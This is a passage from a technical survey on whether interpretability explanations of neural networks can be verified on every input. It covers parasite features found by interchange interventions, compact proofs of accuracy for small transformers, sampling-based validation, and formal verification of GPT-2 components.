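*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem and gives an example in which the model can do the task. The example starts with the deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this hypothesis, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

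Suppose we give an ordinary language model an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same on every input. But a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model more likely to output "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found one in the language model Pythia-1B without adding a neuron.

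Their theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can make such a connection:

1. The model has a steering direction. Moving the activations past a threshold s on one side produces one output, and moving them past −s produces the other.
2. The model has a discriminating direction, along which the two classes of input lie beyond +d and −d.
3. The classes are compact enough. Let m be the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero along the steering direction, g the smallest gap between an ordinary activation and a steering threshold, and w the widest spread within one class along the discriminating direction. Then g/w must be greater than (m + s)/2d.

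The third condition is easier to understand if we think of the map as an amplifier that multiplies differences along the discriminating direction by some factor c and adds them to the steering direction. A swap between classes has to move the activations past the opposite threshold. Since the classes are at least 2d apart, this works if 2dc is greater than m + s. A swap within a class must not cross a threshold, which is guaranteed if cw is less than g. A suitable c exists exactly when condition 3 holds. For example, if d = 1, s = 2, m = 3, g = 0.5 and w = 0.1, any factor between 2.5 and 5 works.

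None of these conditions requires the model to use the discriminating direction to steer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a version of the result for rotations under stricter conditions, so it can apply to the usual form of distributed alignment search.

A perfect score on every pair also requires the model's ordinary answers to agree with the algorithm. The gender hypothesis fails this requirement, since a competent model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Testing every pair would therefore expose the gender hypothesis, but it would not expose a parasite feature whose algorithm gives the right answers.

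Their second example is of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. The variable is true for 27 + 64 = 91 and false for 18 + 11 = 29. Replacing its value in the first problem with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations alone couldn't align this variable with the model. A slightly more flexible map, which applies a rotation and then a linear function to two of the resulting coordinates, could align it much better. But within those two coordinates, problems with a carry differed from problems without one along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. When the same kind of map aligned a genuine variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

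Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. They also used the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with the signal being a genuine carry variable.

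This is good evidence that the model does its addition almost entirely without the feature that controlled its answers. It isn't conclusive, because the drop is slightly larger than expected from the random removals, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model may represent one non-linearly, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues note.

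### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but draw a different conclusion from it. They propose that a system implements an algorithm whenever some permitted map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the system, and they are willing to permit any map. In their view, even an unnatural map gives real control, because an experimenter can use it to produce every effect that the algorithm predicts, but it may not provide a good explanation.

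A circuit for the task with two pairs of shapes illustrates the difference. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No part records whether the second pair matches, but a map can recover this by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. The circuit therefore implements the natural algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. But to set "the first pair matches" to true, an experimenter has to fix D₁ and rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit works by comparing each pair.

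Geiger, Harding and Icard think this hesitation reflects what people want from an explanation. People seldom care only about a fixed list of inputs. They want to predict what a system will do on untested inputs or after further training, and the task is often only loosely defined. The map matters here because an algorithm helps with prediction only if the system fits new inputs into it. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as a partial reason to prefer linear maps, and cite the study in which such maps helped predict a language model's errors on changed prompts. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

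This is a reasonable account of why some maps are better than others and why a perfect score on a fixed set of inputs can be true but uninformative. But it doesn't give researchers a rule for deciding in advance which maps to allow. The carry-one result shows that requiring a linear map isn't enough. Success on new inputs isn't a complete safeguard either, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues scored their maps on prompts held out of training. A parasite feature will carry over to any new prompt on which both its directions still work.

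## What would it take to reach a claim about every input?

A researcher needs more than a high score to reach a claim about every input. One option is to assume something about the kind of function the network computes, which can make a small sample enough. Another is to test every case, if there is enough computing power. A third is to prove the claim from the network's weights, without running the network on most inputs.

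### When high agreement implies identity

Two low-degree polynomials that agree on a small share of points agree everywhere. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to polynomials over a finite field F, a set of |F| numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the integers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101. A polynomial's total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so x²y has total degree 3. By the lemma, two polynomials of total degree at most d are identical if they agree on more than a fraction d/|F| of all points.

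Suppose a program should compute xy modulo 101, and we know that it computes some polynomial of total degree at most 2. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree on at most 2/101 of the 10,201 possible inputs, which is 202 inputs. So if the program is right on 203 inputs, it is right on all of them. The limit can't be lower, because xy + x(x − 1) equals xy whenever x is 0 or 1, which is exactly 202 inputs.

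A wrong polynomial of this kind passes a random test at most 2 percent of the time, so it passes five independent tests with a probability of at most three in a billion. Without the assumption about degree, it would take about a billion successes to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below three in a billion, and some inputs could still fail.

The lemma is useful only when the degree is low, and every function on these 10,201 points can be written as a polynomial. For example, (1 − x¹⁰⁰)(1 − y¹⁰⁰) is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 everywhere else. Adding it to xy gives a program that is wrong on a single input. The degree is then 200, which is more than |F|, so the lemma doesn't limit how many inputs a wrong program can get right.

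Neural networks in general satisfy no comparable condition. Many are built from ReLU neurons, which output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With three of them, anyone can add a narrow spike to a network's output:

(1/w) · [ ReLU(x − a + w) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w) ].

This is 1 at x = a and 0 wherever x is more than w away from a. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and w is one millionth, the networks with and without the spike agree on 99.9998 percent of inputs. Since w can be as small as we like, no level of agreement below 100 percent rules out a spike.

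A limit on how steeply the output can change would exclude the narrowest regions of disagreement, but it helps little when there are many inputs. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and every disagreement has to fill a cube with sides of 0.1. The cube covers 10 percent of the range when there is one input, but only one part in ten billion of the space when there are ten.

The lemma also applies to exact values, whereas IIA measures how often answers match. Suppose one network answers True when x − 0.5 is positive, and another answers True when x − 0.5001 is positive. Both expressions have degree 1 and are never equal, yet the networks give the same answer on 99.99 percent of inputs between 0 and 1.

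### Testing every case

Enumeration requires no assumption about the function, but the number of cases grows quickly, especially for interchange tests.

| Input | Number of inputs | Base and source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of shapes | 81 | 6,561 |
| Two permutations of five objects | 14,400 | 207 million |
| Four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 | 16.8 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 64 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁷² |
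| Ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁹⁴ |

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that running a small transformer on all 16.8 million four-token inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, which a processor performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in less than two seconds. If an interchange test takes as many operations as an ordinary run, the same processor would need about nine months to test one swap on every pair of inputs. Testing a swap of two variables, each taken from a different source input, on every combination of inputs would take more than 12 million years.

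In some networks, the aligned activations take only two values, so two swaps per base are enough to cover every source. This is rare in trained networks, because different inputs usually produce different activations.

For sequences of twenty tokens, even ordinary runs on every input are infeasible. Gross and colleagues estimate that they would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

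### Proof from the weights

Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a network could replace most of this work. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task they call Max-of-4. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of those possible. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

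The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the network usually outputs the largest number. This is harder when other numbers are close to the largest. With one 40 and three 39s, for example, the 40 receives only about 53 percent of the attention. A direct path that bypasses the attention head also carries the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

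Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. Almost all the length is in the second part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation.

The calculation has to allow for parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume these parts take the values that do the most damage, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages, and call this pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 points over its nearest rival, and two unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 1 and 2 points. The final lead is at least 2, so the answer is right whatever the unexplained parts do. If the explained parts gave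 a lead of only 2.5, the worst case would be −0.5, and the proof would count the input as wrong even if the network answers it correctly.

### The price of a shorter proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and gives the exact accuracy. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 17, for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 17. Attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 12s can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the network is right on every sequence that has 40 as its largest number, ends in 17, and has only 40s, 17s and either 5s or 12s (but not both) in the other places, it is right on the original too. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

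The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, because that would take cubic time. Instead, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, they count the model's answer as wrong without checking it. They also find each component's worst case separately, though these worst cases may never occur together.

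Suppose one component contributes 10 points when the last number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another contributes within 1 point of 0 when it is even and within 1 point of 10 when it is odd. Their sum is always at least 9. But adding their separate minimums gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because this treats the last number as odd for one component and even for the other. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average part of one component into the other before taking minimums, which recovers the correct figure of 9 in this example. In their main sub-cubic proof, the same step doubles the bound.

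These are the average results for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the averages | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path | 0.000003 | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Going from cubic to sub-cubic reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points. The cubic method also works on longer sequences. When the task was to find the largest of twenty numbers, it proved an average accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

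The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that worst-case errors compound. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, and this product is very close to a much simpler matrix. Each of the four matrices can also be simplified with only a small error. But a proof that assumes these errors combine in the worst possible way overestimates the error in the product by orders of magnitude, which makes the accuracy bound trivial. In the real network the errors mostly don't reinforce one another. Nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often none exists.

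They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. That might scale better, but it would give up the guarantee.

### A proved average

These proofs bound average accuracy. A network with 99.92 percent accuracy gets about 13,400 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong, so no proof can show that it is right on every input. At most about 2,400 of the errors can be on sequences made up only of numbers from 0 to 6, for which the copying step tends to be unreliable, so most of the errors have some other cause.

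The proofs still establish more than a sampled average of the same size would. They divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each group, so they can also bound the average accuracy under any other distribution of valid sequences. For the average network, the cubic proof shows that the output is correct on nearly 16 million sequences and leaves about 790,000 unproved. The network is correct on most of those too, but the proof gives no guarantee if an adversary chooses from them.

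Like a refinement mapping, the explanation guides the proof. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound, but it can't make the conclusion false.

Gross and colleagues state their theorem for any score, not just accuracy, so in principle the inputs could be pairs and the score could be the result of an interchange test. The proof would then give a guaranteed minimum for IIA over all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs. If that minimum were 100 percent, the proof would establish that every pair passes the test.

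### Explanations that prove nothing

A follow-up reached 100 percent for at least one network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues added a third and tried to turn explanations into proofs.

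The method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer's score leads in that network, and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the most the scores can differ, the real network must be right. Under the new explanation, the idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run gives its lead on all 14,400 inputs.

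The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. The bound was zero for about half of the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined those networks and found that many did not fit the explanation. One of the earlier explanations, based on cosets (a way of dividing permutations into equal groups), gave a bound of zero for every network.

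The comparison with interventions is particularly relevant to IIA. Earlier researchers had supported the coset explanation with causal interventions on the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the explanation. A bound of zero is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been too pessimistic, and the coset explanation does describe real features of the networks.

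In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and call compact proofs a promising approach. Jaburi also helped develop such proofs.

### MLPs and automatic proofs

The Max-of-4 networks have no MLP layers, which are the hardest part of a transformer to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues addressed this for networks that add two numbers modulo 59. They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. Because the curve's slope is limited, they could bound the approximation error using only the weights. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't require running the MLP on all 3,481 inputs.

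Their modest standard for a meaningful result required the error to be smaller than the quantity being approximated. Meeting this standard doesn't prove that the network's answers are right.

In these studies, people had to work out a proof strategy by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, a trained model that describes the activations of many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the description's error from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K, then

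error after the layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error from the layer.

Errors compound here too. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. The resulting accuracy bounds were vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer, so the method is a plausible starting point, though it can't yet certify a language model.

### Checking every layer by sampling

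It is also possible to test an interpretation at every stage without proving anything. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network into parts and the interpretation into matching steps. One function translates activations into the interpretation's variables, and another translates back. They then set four requirements:

| Requirement | What has to match |
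|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated activations after several parts, and the interpretation's result after the same number of steps |
| Component equivalence | The same two results after one part, when the interpretation starts from the network's own translated activations |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer, and its answer when the interpretation replaces all parts up to some point |
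| Component replaceability | The network's answer, and its answer when the interpretation replaces one part |

Each match has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random input. Palumbo and colleagues check all four requirements on samples, with exact binomial intervals, so none of the checks is a proof. They also propose two informal requirements, but leave them for future work.

If component equivalence held on every input, it would be condition 2 of a refinement mapping, with the network's parts as steps. Prefix equivalence would then follow by induction. If each of n parts fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the failures can add up as they do over program steps, and the whole chain can fail on up to a fraction nε of inputs. This is why Palumbo and colleagues test whole prefixes as well as single parts.

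Unlike IIA, the two equivalence requirements compare internal representations directly, but they are still averages over a chosen distribution. One of the networks studied decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Such a formula can be written in up to 10²⁰ ways, too many to test them all.

### Why exact verification is hard

For a ReLU network, a verifier can in principle always decide whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output. Each neuron is either on or off, and once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But 512 neurons have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

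Clever methods can skip most of these combinations, but no known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. We can see why by building a network that checks a logical formula. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 when "a or b or not c" is true and 0 when it is false. The sum of m such expressions reaches m only if all m clauses are true. The inputs could also be fractions, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so one more neuron per variable detects them. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum reaches m would also decide quickly whether any such formula can be true. Nobody knows how to do that.

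Verification is much easier in a small region, where most neurons can't switch between on and off. If only 20 can switch, about a million combinations remain, and a verifier can rule out many of them together. This helps explain why the certified circuits described earlier cover only small neighbourhoods of a few images. Verifiers also often approximate, as Hadad and colleagues note, by computing bounds on the output that allow for the approximation error. Such a verifier may fail to prove a true claim, but it won't prove a false one unless it has a bug or a rounding problem.

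Rounding is a practical concern because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest between 13 verifiers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In the 2026 contest, a counterexample that relies on the tolerance no longer overturns a proof.

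The contest's test problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Each VGG-16 problem covers only a limited region of inputs, and verifiers still often run out of time.

### Language models

Recent attempts to certify parts of language models have also used small regions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. It examines whether a head still attends most to the same word when every number in the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its words) changes by up to a fixed amount.

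Earlier researchers had classed two heads in the first layer as having the same function, detecting repeated names. When the numbers changed by up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 prompts but the other on only one prompt, a difference absent from the published classification.

However, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified regions contain no other sentence. For deeper layers, the calculation also uses an error term that they estimate by sampling and then multiply by a safety factor, so those results are not complete proofs. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 percent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Random sampling and a directed search found no counterexamples in 91 percent of cases. The difference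 consists of cases that the method could neither prove nor refute.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) considered regions large enough to include synonyms. They studied replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model using features that people can label. For GPT-2, they proved limits on how far each replacement's output can differ from the original's. The differences were substantial, especially in later layers. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind reduced its proved limit by about 90 percent. They also verified replacements for single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

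Verifiers can't yet handle a full language model, so the proof had to treat each layer separately. For each layer, the region was built from the activations that a sample of altered sentences produced. The proof covers every point in that region, but it doesn't show that every altered sentence produces activations inside it.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by proving that all possible outputs of one layer lie within the region verified for the next. Invariants in refinement proofs work the same way, with program steps in place of layers. The proposal doesn't work yet because the verified regions are too small. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region would have to be about five times larger.
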